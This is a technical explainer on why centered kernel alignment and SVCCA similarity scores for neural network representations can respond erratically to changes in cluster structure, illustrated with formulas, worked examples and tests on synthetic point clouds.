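# Why centered kernel alignment and related similarity scores can change erratically when cluster structure changes

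## The scores, and what it means for cluster structure to change

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) and singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) measure how similar two neural networks are internally. To use either, a researcher gives both networks the same inputs, records the activity of one layer in each, and computes a single number, from 0 for unrelated layers to 1 for equivalent ones. SVCCA was introduced in 2017 and has largely been replaced by CKA, introduced in 2019, which Usama and Chang (2026) call the current standard in *Convergence Without Understanding*. Both scores may stay flat, jump, or move in no consistent order when the inputs form a different number of clusters in one network than in the other, or the same clusters in a different arrangement.

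### Representations

Each unit, or neuron, in a layer outputs a number for every input, so the outputs of p units for n inputs form a matrix with n rows and p columns. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines this matrix as the representation of the inputs at that layer. Each row is a point in p-dimensional space, so a representation is a cloud of n points, and the clusters discussed here are clusters in that cloud.

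When two representations come from the same inputs in the same order, row i of one and row i of the other belong to the same input. Both scores depend on this pairing of rows. The columns are not paired, and the two layers can have different numbers of units.

Researchers compare representations to answer different questions. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, asked whether networks of the same design learn similar things from different random starting weights ("seeds"), and which layer of one architecture corresponds to which layer of another. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, compared each layer during training with its final state and found that layers near the input settle first. Usama and Chang averaged linear CKA over all 91 pairs of 14 language models from different families.

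CKA is also used to measure how fine-tuning, the additional training of a finished model on a narrower task, changes each layer. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) also uses it to study whether translation models fine-tuned on separate languages can be merged into one. Between copies fine-tuned for different languages, late-layer CKA often stayed above 0.95 on the source-language side but fell in some cases below 0.20 on the target side. The study interprets low values as a sign that fine-tuning has reorganised the copies in ways that may interfere with merging, so the score can affect the decision whether to merge them.

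Two networks can't be compared simply by matching unit 1 with unit 1, because the numbering of units is arbitrary. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) explains that independent training runs often learn essentially the same features but assign them to different neurons. Reordering the units would solve this if each feature were confined to one unit, but features are often spread across several. Raghu and colleagues trained two small networks on the same toy problem from different starting weights. The most active neurons in the two networks looked unrelated, but suitable weighted sums of neurons were nearly identical up to sign. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, they replaced the output of a 512-unit layer with its projection onto 25 such weighted sums and lost almost no accuracy. Keeping 100 individual neurons gave lower accuracy than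 keeping 20 of the weighted sums.

### Linear CKA

CKA can compare two representations without a correspondence between their units. It first measures how similar every input is to every other input within each representation. This gives two n by n tables, whatever the widths of the layers, which can be compared entry by entry because the inputs are paired.

The calculation begins with centering: subtract from each column its mean, which shifts the whole cloud so that its average sits at the origin. Let X and Y be the two centered representations. The Gram matrix of X is XX′ (the prime marks a transpose), and its entry in row i and column j is the inner product of points i and j. That entry is large and positive when the two points lie far out in the same direction, and negative when they lie on opposite sides of the mean. Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two Gram matrices,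 with each matrix treated as one long vector of n² numbers:

CKA = ⟨XX′, YY′⟩ / (‖XX′‖ · ‖YY′‖)

Here ⟨ , ⟩ means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. *SOTAlign* (2026), a paper on aligning vision and language models, includes a proof that CKA is exactly this cosine. A second form gives the same value:

CKA = ‖X′Y‖² / (‖X′X‖ · ‖Y′Y‖)

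The matrix X′Y has one entry for every pair of units, one from each network, and that entry is their covariance up to a constant. Comparing inputs with inputs therefore gives the same score as comparing every unit in one network with every unit in the other. The second form also shows why the score can't be negative, although cosines in general can be, because the numerator is a square.

Four inputs and one unit per network are enough for an example. Let the unit in the first network output 0, 1, 2, 3 and the unit in the second 0, 1, 10, 11. The first cloud is an evenly spaced row, the second a pair of tight pairs. Centering turns them into −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and −5.5, −4.5, 4.5, 5.5. The top left entries of the two Gram matrices are then 2.25 and 30.25, and the top right entries −2.25 and −30.25. Multiplying all sixteen matching entries and adding gives 441. The norms are 5 and 101, so

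CKA = 441 / (5 × 101) = 441/505 ≈ 0.87.

In the second form, X′Y is the single number 8.25 + 2.25 + 2.25 + 8.25 = 21, whose square is again 441. When X and Y each have one unit, linear CKA is their squared correlation.

The same example shows that CKA depends heavily on how the outputs are paired. Swapping the second and third outputs of the second network gives 0, 10, 1, 11. The set of points on the line is unchanged, but X′Y drops to 12, and CKA with the evenly spaced row falls to 144/505, about 0.29.

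Linear CKA stays the same if you reorder the units, rotate or reflect the cloud, or scale the whole cloud by one factor, but it generally changes if you stretch the cloud along only one direction.

### CKA with a Gaussian kernel

An inner product is one way to say how similar two points are. CKA accepts others, which go by the name of kernels, and the usual alternative is the Gaussian or radial basis function (RBF) kernel. It assigns to two points at distance d the similarity

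exp(−d² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for coincident points and fades towards 0 with distance. RBF CKA puts these values in the Gram matrix, centers the matrix by rows and columns, and takes the cosine as before. The bandwidth σ sets how near two points must be to count as similar.

There is no standard way to choose σ. Kornblith and colleagues set it to a fraction of the median distance between points, which also keeps the score unchanged when all the distances are scaled by the same factor. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) sets σ² to the median squared distance. It uses RBF CKA to test whether a language model's internal states for an abstract rule are similar when the rule appears in two vocabularies that share no words.

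In the four-point example, setting σ to 0.4 of the median distance gives 0.6 for the evenly spaced row and 3.8 for the two pairs. Neighbours one unit apart then have similarity 0.25 in the row and 0.97 in the pairs, while points in different pairs have similarity of at most 0.06. The kernel therefore treats each pair almost as a single point. RBF CKA is about 0.74, compared with 0.87 for linear CKA. A different fraction would give a different score, so an RBF CKA value means little without its bandwidth.

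### SVCCA, and the case for CKA

SVCCA compares representations through their units, which are the columns of X and Y. It uses canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds a weighted sum of the columns of X and a weighted sum of the columns of Y that correlate as strongly as possible. Their correlation is the first canonical correlation. CCA then finds the most strongly correlated pair of weighted sums that are uncorrelated with those already found, and repeats this step until the smaller representation has no directions left.

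When applied directly to a network layer, CCA treats low-variance directions the same as high-variance ones, and Raghu and colleagues regarded many low-variance directions as mostly noise. SVCCA therefore starts with a singular value decomposition, which sorts the directions of a centered cloud by how much of its variance each explains. SVCCA keeps just enough of the top directions to explain 99% of the variance, runs CCA on them, and averages the canonical correlations to get the score. In the four-point example, each side has only one direction, so SVCCA equals the plain correlation, 21/√505 or about 0.93. This is the square root of linear CKA, a relationship specific to the one-unit case.

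Kornblith and colleagues had two objections to CCA-type scores. First, CCA gives the same answer after any invertible linear transformation of either representation, including one that stretches a negligible direction until it becomes the largest. They proved that a score with this property cannot distinguish between any two full-rank representations once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, and convolutional networks can have layers that wide. Second, the relative size of directions matters because it is consistent across training runs and largely determines the distances between inputs. A score that ignores size rates two networks that agree only in their largest directions the same as two that agree only in their smallest. SVCCA reduces both problems by dropping low-variance directions, but it still weights the remaining directions equally.

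The replacement was an existing formula. Kernel alignment dates from work on kernel methods in the early 2000s, and Kornblith and colleagues note that linear CKA coincides with the RV coefficient of 1976 and with Tucker's congruence coefficient of 1951. Their contribution was to argue that CKA suits neural networks and to support the argument with a test.

"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tested the scores on ten convolutional networks with the same ten-layer design but different starting weights. For each layer, the task was to find the most similar layer in each of the other networks, which should be the layer in the same position. Linear CKA picked the correct layer 99.3% of the time, SVCCA 9.9% (15.1% with squared correlations), and mean canonical correlation 1.4%. RBF CKA matched linear CKA when the kernel width σ was 0.8 of the median distance between examples,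 but fell to 80.6% at 0.2. Every score did reasonably well on transformers, so the gap depends on the kind of network.

This was strong evidence for CKA, but the test result depends only on which layer has the highest score. A score could do well on this test even if it did not fall steadily as two representations grew apart, or if 0.9 did not mean twice as much difference as 0.95.

### Four ways for cluster structure to change

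"The cluster structure changed" can describe four different events, and the evidence on CKA looks quite different from one to the next.

Clusters can split or merge, which changes how many there are. The four-point example is a small case of this, with the points evenly spaced in a row in one network and grouped into two pairs in the other. In an image classifier, this would happen if an early layer put all dogs in one cluster and a later layer separated the breeds.

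Clusters can also move apart while their number and members stay the same. If the second network's outputs went from 0, 1, 10, 11 to 0, 1, 100, 101, there would still be two clusters with the same inputs in each, but the gap between them would be wider.

Inputs can move from one cluster to another, as the second and third did when the values went from 0, 1, 10, 11 to 0, 10, 1, 11. An unlabeled plot of the points would look the same before and after, because the only change is in which input is at which point.

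Finally, the overall shape can change. A ring of points may close up into a blob, or a blob may stretch into a chain. Topology describes part of this change. It covers the features of a cloud that survive stretching, such as the number of separate pieces and the presence of loops. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity*, use the term for the whole range from simple clusters to loops and voids. A ring and a blob are each one piece, but the ring has a loop. A blob and a chain have the same topology, although the distances between their points can differ greatly.

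In practice the four kinds of change occur together. Splitting one cluster into five requires moving points, and the phrase "five clusters" leaves open how far apart the clusters are and whether they lie in a row, around a circle or at random. Linear CKA and SVCCA take coordinates as input, and neither formula includes the number of clusters.

### Kendall's tau and the puzzle

To check whether a score follows a change, one can build a series of clouds in which the change grows step by step, and see whether the scores are in the same order. Kendall's tau measures the agreement. It is the number of pairs of clouds that the score puts in the right order, minus the number it puts in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. If four clouds, each further from the original than the last, receive difference scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, then five of the six pairs are in order and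 one is not, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A perfect ordering gives 1, a perfectly reversed one gives −1, and a score unrelated to the change gives values around 0. Tau ignores the size of the steps, so difference scores that rose at every step but only from 0.100 to 0.101 overall would still give a tau of 1.

The natural series for clusters adds one cluster at each step. *Representation Topology Divergence* (2022), which introduced a rival score based on topology, reports such a test, comparing a single cluster with point clouds containing 2, 3 and so on up to 12 clusters. Similarity, in the ordinary sense of the word, should fall as the number of clusters rises. CKA's scores followed no consistent order, even though CKA had picked out matching layers 99 times in 100.

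## What the formulas of CKA and SVCCA register about clusters

Linear CKA depends only on covariances. In its second form, ‖X′Y‖² / (‖X′X‖ · ‖Y′Y‖), the numerator uses the covariances between the two networks, and the denominator uses those within each network. If the clusters in one network change but these covariances stay the same, the score also stays the same.

Suppose three networks, each with a single unit, receive the same four inputs. The first outputs 0, 1, 2, 3. The second outputs −1, 0, 0, 1, which makes three clusters, and the third outputs −1, −0.75, 0.75, 1, which makes two. Linear CKA between single units is their squared correlation, so the first network scores 3²/(5 × 2) = 0.9 against the second and 3.75²/(5 × 3.125) = 0.9 against the third.

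### Directions with high variance count most

Kornblith and colleagues rewrote the formula in a way that shows which covariances matter. Describe each cloud by its principal directions: the direction of greatest variance, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. Let λᵢ be the variance of X along its i-th direction and μⱼ the variance of Y along its j-th. Every input has a coordinate along each direction, and rᵢⱼ is the correlation between the inputs' coordinates along direction i of X and direction j of Y. Then

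CKA = Σ λᵢ μⱼ rᵢⱼ² / (√Σλᵢ² · √Σμⱼ²),

where the sum in the numerator runs over all pairs of directions. Without the λs and μs, the numerator would be the sum of squared canonical correlations, so linear CKA is a CCA score with variances as weights.

CKA weights each squared correlation by two variances, so its sensitivity to a direction rises steeply with that direction's variance. Suppose Y is a copy of X except that its coordinates along direction i are unrelated to the originals. CKA is then 1 − λᵢ²/Σλ². A direction with a tenth of the leading variance lowers the score by a hundredth as much as the leading direction does. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves this quadratic dependence and confirms it by perturbing single principal directions of a neural dataset. A related score, normalized Bures similarity, depends only linearly on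 the same variance.

*Geometric Stability* (2026) reports that deleting the leading principal direction from synthetic representations lowered linear CKA with the original from 1.0 to 0.27. By the formula above, that direction must have held about 93% of the sum of squared variances. Adding a little noise outside the directions that explained 90% of the variance left CKA above 0.999.

The same weighting can be expressed in terms of distances. *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (Alvarez, 2026) proves that centering the table of inner products gives the same matrix as centering the table of squared distances multiplied by −½. Linear CKA therefore compares squared distances. Before centering, a pair of inputs ten times as far apart as another pair has an entry a hundred times as large, so wide gaps between clusters contribute far more to the score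 than small ones.

### Ten clusters, split, merged and moved

Suppose a layer maps 1,000 inputs to ten clusters of 100. All the inputs in a cluster lie at one point, and the distance between any two clusters, called the spacing, is the same. This is an idealised version of a late layer in a ten-class image classifier. Kornblith and colleagues found that two CIFAR-10 networks trained from different starting weights shared about ten directions in the layer before the output, as many as there are classes. The numbers below are calculated from the formulas under these assumptions.

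Three equidistant clusters form an equilateral triangle, which has equal variance in both directions of its plane. Four form a regular tetrahedron, with equal variance in three directions. In general, k equal and equidistant clusters have equal variance in k − 1 directions, so the ten clusters have nine such directions.

Now let each cluster split in two in the second network, with all twenty halves again equidistant. The second cloud has 19 directions of equal variance. Since an input's new cluster determines its old one, the old nine sets of coordinates can be recovered from the new 19. With equal variances the choice of axes is free, so nine of the new axes can be made to match the old nine exactly. Setting every variance to 1, the numerator of CKA is 9 and the denominator is √9 × √19, which gives √(9/19) = 0.69. The same reasoning holds for any k equal clusters refined into m:

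CKA = √((k − 1)/(m − 1)).

The formula also covers merging, because the order of the two networks doesn't matter. If the ten clusters merge into five equidistant pairs, k is 5, m is 10, and CKA is √(4/9) ≈ 0.67.

The third change keeps the number of clusters the same but moves one of them very far away. Almost all the variance of the second cloud then lies along a single direction, which separates the distant cluster from the other nine. The coordinates along this direction match those along one of the nine original directions, so the numerator of CKA is 1, the denominator is √9 × 1 = 3, and CKA is 1/3.

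| Change to the ten clusters | Clusters afterwards | Linear CKA | SVCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each splits in two, all twenty equidistant | 20 | 0.69 | 1 |
| They merge in pairs, all five equidistant | 5 | 0.67 | 1 |
| One moves very far away | 10 | 0.33 | 1 |

Linear CKA is lowest for the one change that keeps both the number of clusters and their members the same. It is also nearly the same whether the number of clusters doubles or halves.

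These values depend on the distances between clusters. If the two halves of each old cluster are half as far from each other as from the other clusters, CKA is 0.99, even though there are still twenty clusters. Let v be the variance along each of the ten directions that the splits create, divided by the variance along each of the nine old directions. CKA is then 3/√(9 + 10v²), which is 1 when v is 0, 0.69 when v is 1, and close to 0 when v is very large. Going from ten clusters to twenty can therefore give almost any score. Merging two of the ten clusters at their midpoint has a small effect, because it removes only one direction and CKA is √(8/9), or 0.94.

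CKA falls smoothly as the cluster moves farther away. If the cluster moves at right angles to all the others, CKA is 0.90 after one spacing, 0.62 after two, 0.39 after five and 0.35 after ten. At about 1.7 spacings it is 0.69, the same as for the equidistant split into twenty, so a reader could not tell the two changes apart from the score alone.

Both scores change when inputs move between clusters. Randomly reassigning the 1,000 inputs among the same ten positions leaves the unlabeled cloud of points unchanged, but lowers linear CKA to about 0.01 and SVCCA to about 0.08.

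Real clusters also have some spread. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) calculates that when one of two otherwise identical representations gains large, irrelevant noise in many directions, CKA falls to at most about √(k/P), where k is the number of directions in the clean representation and P is the number of inputs. For the ten clusters, this is √(9/1000), or 0.09. The splitting formula gives almost the same value, √(9/999), because strong noise in many directions puts every input far from every other, which in effect splits the ten clusters into 1,000.

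The splitting formula is undefined when k is 1, because a single cluster without spread has no variance and CKA becomes 0/0. When the baseline is a single cluster, as it was in the test with 2 to 12 clusters, any score must come from the scatter of points inside that cluster.

### The subset-translation theorem

The value of 1/3 for the distant cluster is a special case of a theorem. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied what they call subset translation: some of the points in a cloud move together by one vector, and the rest stay where they are. Let X be the original centered cloud, S the set of points that stay, and ρ the share of all points that S contains. As the others move farther and farther away, linear CKA between the original cloud and the altered one approaches

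ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖mean of S‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²) × √PR.

The middle factor is the squared distance from the origin to the mean of the unmoved points, divided by the average squared distance from the origin to all points, both measured in the original cloud. PR is the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², which measures the effective number of dimensions. It is 1 when all the variance lies in one direction and p when p directions share it equally.

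The proof takes only a few steps with the weighted formula. Far enough out, the altered cloud has in effect one direction, along which all the moved points have one coordinate and all the unmoved points have another. Only one μ remains, and it cancels, leaving

CKA → Σ λᵢ rᵢ² / √Σλᵢ²,

where rᵢ is the correlation between the coordinates along direction i of X and the label "moved" or "unmoved". The numerator is the part of X's variance that lies between the two groups, which is ρ(1 − ρ) times the squared distance between their means. Because X is centered, the two means balance around the origin, and the distance between them is the length of S's mean divided by 1 − ρ. The numerator is therefore ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖mean of S‖². The denominator equals Σλ/√PR, by the definition of the participation ratio, and Σλ is the mean of ‖x‖². Dividing gives the theorem.

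The limit can also be read as the share of the original variance that lies between the moved and unmoved points, multiplied by the square root of the effective dimension, as measured by the participation ratio. For the ten clusters, one of nine equal directions separates the moved cluster from the rest, so the share is 1/9, the participation ratio is 9, and the limit is 1/9 × √9 = 1/3. The theorem's terms give the same result. With nine clusters unmoved, ρ is 0.9 and ρ/(1 − ρ) is 9. The mean of the nine lies opposite the tenth cluster, at a ninth of its distance from the origin, so the middle factor is (1/9)² = 1/81, and the limit is 9 × 1/81 × 3 = 1/3. Davari and colleagues state the theorem for ρ up to one half, so this case relies on their corollary, which extends it to larger values.

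The limit does not depend on the direction of the move. The number of clusters matters here only because each extra equidistant cluster adds one effective dimension. With k such clusters, linear CKA approaches 1/√(k − 1) as one cluster moves far away. For two clusters the limit is 1, and widening the gap between two tight clusters leaves linear CKA unchanged. For a hundred clusters the limit is 0.10.

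One corollary covers the case where only one of n inputs differs in position between the two clouds. The factor that depends on ρ is then about 1/n, so the limit is tiny for any large dataset. In the ten-cluster example, moving one input out of 1,000 gives a limit of 0.003, compared with 0.33 for moving a whole cluster of 100. A single input has to move farther than a cluster to lower CKA to the same score, because it contributes less variance. CKA falls to 0.35 when the single input is about 20 spacings away, or when the whole cluster is ten spacings away.

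Davari and colleagues expect the other two factors to be small in practice, partly because weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, keeps activations small. This is a weak reason, because the middle factor is a ratio that doesn't change when the whole cloud shrinks, and the root of the participation ratio is never below 1. The conclusion about outliers still holds, since the middle factor is about 1 for an input at a typical distance from the origin, and 1/n outweighs the other factors.

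Another corollary applies to classification when a flat boundary separates the moved points from the unmoved ones. If the move is parallel to that boundary, every point stays on its own side and at the same distance from it. The same linear classifier therefore works before and after the move with the same margins, while CKA falls to the limit in the theorem. Such a move also has no effect on the next layer of a network if that layer's weights are at right angles to it. Davari and colleagues also applied such moves to a trained network's activations, and CKA fell as the theorem predicts.

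The same mechanism can raise the score. Suppose both networks place the same cluster ten spacings away but divide the other 900 inputs into nine clusters in unrelated ways. The distant cluster dominates the variance in both, so linear CKA is above 0.999. Consistent with this, Davari and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a few dominant inputs can produce high CKA between the late layers of very large networks.

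### The same features with low CKA

A distant cluster stretches the cloud in one direction, and so does a network that represents one feature with more units than another. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, use this to prove that two networks can have matching features and still have linear CKA near 0. Their example has two features of equal variance that are uncorrelated with each other. Network A has M copies of the first feature and one copy of the second, and network B has the reverse. The layer that reads them divides its weights among the copies, so both networks compute exactly the same function, and an invertible linear map turns one representation into the other. Linear CKA between them is

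2M/(M² + 1),

which is 1 for M = 1, 0.8 for M = 2, 0.2 for M = 10, and approaches 0 as M grows.

Suppose the first feature separates left from right and the second separates top from bottom, so that the inputs form four clusters at the corners of a square. Making M copies of a feature stretches the square by a factor of √M in that feature's direction. The clusters then form a wide rectangle in network A and a tall one in network B, but both networks have the same four clusters with the same members.

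This example proves that such pairs exist, but it doesn't show how often training produces such unequal numbers of copies. The main theorems of *Contravariance Theory* concern networks without redundant units, and removing the duplicates in this example brings CKA back to 1.

Yamins and Nayebi prove that if linear CKA is close to 1, the two representations match closely after a shift, a rotation and a single change of scale, so one can be predicted accurately from the other with a linear map. In the general case, the share of variance that the prediction misses is at most proportional to √(1 − CKA). Because of the square root, the guarantee is loose unless CKA is very near 1, and a low score doesn't rule out a linear match.

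### SVCCA and its variance cut

SVCCA gives 1 in every row of the table for two related reasons. The first applies when clusters move. Ten equidistant points span nine dimensions, so a linear map followed by a shift can carry them to any other ten positions. Moving one cluster far away is an invertible map of this kind. Canonical correlations do not change under invertible linear maps, so they all stay at 1.

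The second reason concerns splitting and merging. When ten clusters split into twenty, every coordinate in the ten-cluster cloud is a weighted sum of coordinates in the twenty-cluster cloud, so CCA finds nine perfect correlations. SVCCA divides their sum by the number of directions in the smaller representation, which is also nine, so the ten extra directions are left out of the average. Merging the ten clusters into five pairs likewise gives four perfect correlations out of four. This holds only when the clusters span as many directions as their number allows. Clusters around a circle do not, because they all lie in one plane.

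Raghu and colleagues discuss a similar case in the appendix to *SVCCA*. They imagine a 50-dimensional representation A and two 200-dimensional representations, B and C, that both contain A. The other 150 directions are noise in B and useful information in C. Plain CCA gives 50 correlations of 1 whether A is compared with B or with C. They argue that the variance cut separates the cases because it removes the noise from B. The cases then differ in the number of directions kept, 50 for B and 200 for C, but the averaged score is 1 for both. In the ten-cluster example, the split likewise shows up in the corresponding counts, 9 and 19, but not in the score.

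Kornblith and colleagues point out that, because of the cut, SVCCA is unaffected by an invertible linear map only if the map leaves the retained directions the same. If a map stretches a cloud far enough along one direction, another direction that held just over 1% of the variance falls below the 99% cut and drops out of the comparison.

The two rectangles from the previous example show how abrupt this can be. SVCCA is 1 as long as it keeps both directions in both networks. Once each rectangle is about ten times as long as it is wide, the long direction alone explains 99% of the variance, so SVCCA keeps only left-right in network A and only top-bottom in network B. These two directions are uncorrelated, so the score drops from 1 to 0 in one step. Linear CKA is 0.02 at that point and hardly changes.

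The SVCCA score can also jump upwards. Suppose two networks put the inputs in the same two widely separated clusters. Each network also divides the inputs along a second, much smaller direction, and these smaller divisions are unrelated. If the small direction holds 1.1% of the variance in each network, SVCCA averages correlations of 1 and 0 and gives 0.5. At 0.9%, SVCCA discards the small direction and gives 1. Linear CKA is above 0.999 in both cases.

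A distant cluster can have the same effect, because SVCCA's cutoff depends on total variance. In the ten-cluster example, SVCCA starts to drop directions when one cluster is about 7 spacings away, and beyond 21 spacings it keeps only one. Two networks that share only the distant cluster then get a score of 1, but would get about 0.2 if SVCCA kept all nine directions.

Where a jump occurs depends on how much variance researchers choose to keep. *When Neural Networks Using Different Sensors Create Similar Features* (2021) keeps 99.99% of the variance instead of 99%, which would move the rectangles' jump from a ratio of about 10 to about 100. The original definition is ambiguous. The main text of *SVCCA* refers to 99% of the variance, but the formula in its appendix adds up singular values, which are proportional to standard deviations. Under that formula, the jump occurs at a ratio of 99.

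SVCCA is still in use, sometimes in altered form. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), which examines whether networks made to forget training data retain internal traces of it, uses SVCCA as a check on CKA and finds a similar pattern across layers. That agreement is some reassurance, but both scores can be misleadingly high for the same reason, such as a shared distant cluster. *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) replaces the mean with the sum of Fisher z-transformed correlations. This transformation stretches values near 1 and is infinite at 1, so the three cases in the table would have no finite score without some upper limit.

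### What a Gaussian kernel changes

RBF CKA replaces inner products with similarities that fall toward 0 with distance. This doesn't change the score for equidistant clusters without spread. Points in the same cluster are at distance zero, and points in different clusters are all the same distance apart, so the kernel matrix has only two values. After centering and taking the cosine, the score doesn't depend on what those values are. RBF CKA therefore matches the first two rows of the table, 0.69 and 0.67, at every bandwidth.

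Differences appear when the distances vary. The next table compares the original ten clusters with two altered clouds. In the first, each cluster has split into two halves that are half as far from each other as from the other clusters. In the second, one cluster has moved very far away. The median distance between inputs is one spacing in all three clouds.

| Bandwidth σ, as a multiple of the median distance | Each cluster splits into nearby halves | One cluster moves very far away |
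|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.34 |
| Linear CKA | 0.99 | 0.33 |

With a narrow kernel, clusters one spacing apart already have a similarity near 0, so moving one of them farther away hardly changes the score. The halves of a split cluster also have little similarity to each other, so splitting a cluster clearly lowers the score. With a wide kernel, the halves have a similarity near 1, so the split has little effect, and the distant cluster dominates the score. No value of σ in the table makes RBF CKA respond strongly to both changes.

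A narrower kernel does not always solve the problem. In a test by Davari and colleagues with two broad, adjacent clouds of points, RBF CKA fell about as far as linear CKA when σ was half the median distance or more, although they had expected moving points to lower it less. At 0.2 of the median, RBF CKA did not change, but they note that so narrow a kernel may capture only trivial local relationships. RBF CKA also matched layers less accurately at that setting in a test by Kornblith and colleagues.

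According to Alvarez, RBF CKA approaches linear CKA as σ grows, and the difference between them shrinks in proportion to 1/σ². If σ is measured in units of the median distance between points, this begins roughly when σ reaches the cloud's eccentricity, which is its largest distance divided by its median distance. A compact cloud has a low eccentricity, so σ near the median gives almost linear behaviour. This may be why Kornblith and colleagues found similar results with both kernels in most of their experiments. A cluster ten spacings away raises the eccentricity to about 10, which puts the usual bandwidths of 0.2 to 0.8 far below the linear range.

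## Tests on constructed point clouds

In the clusters test in *Representation Topology Divergence*, CKA's scores followed no consistent order. The clouds are simple enough to predict the scores from the covariance formulas, but the prediction depends heavily on which points go into which cluster. The paper also has a test with concentric rings and one with two-dimensional maps of real images. Later papers on topological scores repeated some or all of these tests.

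### The clusters test

The test starts with 300 points drawn at random from a two-dimensional normal distribution centred on the origin. It cuts this cloud into k parts and moves the parts to a circle of radius 10, which makes k separate clusters. The values of k are 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 10 and 12, all of which divide 300 evenly. Each score compares the original cloud with each of the seven altered ones, matching every point to its own moved copy.

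The table gives Kendall's tau between each score and the number of clusters, along with the results of the rings test discussed below. IMD (intrinsic multi-scale distance) is an older score that compares the overall shapes of two clouds without using the pairing between their points.

| Score | Tau, clusters test | Tau, rings test |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.23 | −0.2 |
| SVCCA | 0.14 | −0.2 |
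| IMD | 0.43 | 0.8 |
| RBF CKA, three bandwidths | 0.23, 0.04, 0.14 | – |

The paper's own score, RTD, reached 1.0 on clusters. Seven altered clouds form 21 pairs, so linear CKA's 0.23 corresponds to 13 pairs in one order and 8 in the other, and SVCCA's 0.14 to 12 and 9.

### Why the circle hides the number of clusters

The numbers below are calculated from the formulas, assuming the original cloud has variance 1 in every direction and the parts are equal in size and evenly spaced.

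Linear CKA depends only on covariances, and the covariance of evenly spaced points on a circle is the same for any number of points from three up. Three centres at 0°, 120° and 240° on a circle of radius 1 have horizontal coordinates 1, −0.5 and −0.5 and vertical coordinates 0, 0.87 and −0.87. The average square is 0.5 in both directions. With four centres, the horizontal coordinates are 1, 0, −1 and 0, and their average square is also 0.5. On a circle of radius 10, the centres therefore contribute a variance of 50 along each axis, whether there are three clusters or twelve. Two clusters are an exception, because their centres lie on a line and contribute 100 along one axis and nothing along the other.

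This differs from the earlier case of equidistant clusters, where each new cluster added a direction and lowered the score. Here the clusters lie in a plane, so new ones cannot add directions beyond its two dimensions.

Suppose a program cuts the cloud without using the points' positions, taking the first 300/k points in the list as one part, the next 300/k as another, and so on. Because the points are in random order, each part is a sparser sample of the whole cloud, centred near the origin. With three or more clusters, a point's new coordinate along either axis is its old coordinate, with variance 1, plus the coordinate of its cluster centre, with variance 50. These two terms are unrelated, so the squared correlation between the old and new coordinates is 1/51, or about 0.020, and linear CKA has the same value. With two clusters, linear CKA is 0.014.

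Linear CKA does fall as the circle gets larger. With at least three clusters on a circle of radius R, it equals 1/(1 + R²/2), which is 0.67 at radius 1, 0.33 at radius 2, 0.07 at radius 5 and 0.02 at radius 10. If the test had kept six clusters and widened the circle step by step, linear CKA would have a perfect tau by the same calculation.

As the number of clusters k grows, the share of pairs whose two points lie in the same part falls steadily, from about 50% with two clusters to 8% with twelve. These pairs keep exactly the distance they had before the cut, but linear CKA gives them little weight. The average squared distance between two points is 4 within a part and about 204 over the whole altered cloud, so the score depends almost entirely on where the parts were moved.

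### Sampling noise in the ranking

With 300 points, linear CKA will not be exactly 0.020 in every sample. The mean of a part made of 25 randomly chosen points typically differs from zero by about 0.2 along each axis. Moving the part ten units out turns this offset into a covariance between the old and new positions. For three or more clusters, the covariance between an old coordinate and its new counterpart should be 1, but chance shifts it by about 0.4 in either direction.

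These accidents raise the average score slightly, from 0.020 to about 0.026, and produce a spread of about 0.01. The expected score is the same for 3, 4, 5, 6, 10 and 12 clusters, so CKA ranks those six clouds purely by chance. The cloud with two clusters has a somewhat lower expected score, about 0.019, so CKA would rate it as less similar to the original than any given one of the others about two times in three. If more clusters are supposed to mean more difference, CKA should rate it as more similar than the others.

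Adding points would not fix the ranking. With 30,000 points, the spread would shrink to about 0.001, and CKA would stay nearly constant at 0.020 from three clusters to twelve.

### Three ways to cut the same cloud

The prediction changes completely if the cut follows the positions of the points. One way is to cut the cloud into k equal sectors and push each outwards in the direction it already faces, so that a point on the right of the original cloud ends up on the right of the circle. Another is to cut the cloud into k vertical strips with equal numbers of points and place them around the circle in order, starting with the leftmost strip at the leftmost place. Both give k clusters centred on the same circle as before. The table gives linear CKA with the original cloud, calculated for a very large number of points.

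| Clusters | Cut ignores position | Sectors pushed outwards | Strips laid around the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.020 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 0.020 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| 12 | 0.020 | 0.82 | 0.26 |

When the cloud is split into sectors, its CKA with the original single cluster rises with each increase in the number of sectors. This happens because narrower sectors better preserve each point's direction from the center. With two sectors, a point near the top of the right half moves to the far right with the rest of that half, whereas with twelve it moves to the top. As the number of sectors grows, the clusters merge into a ring on which every point keeps its original direction, and CKA approaches 0.83.

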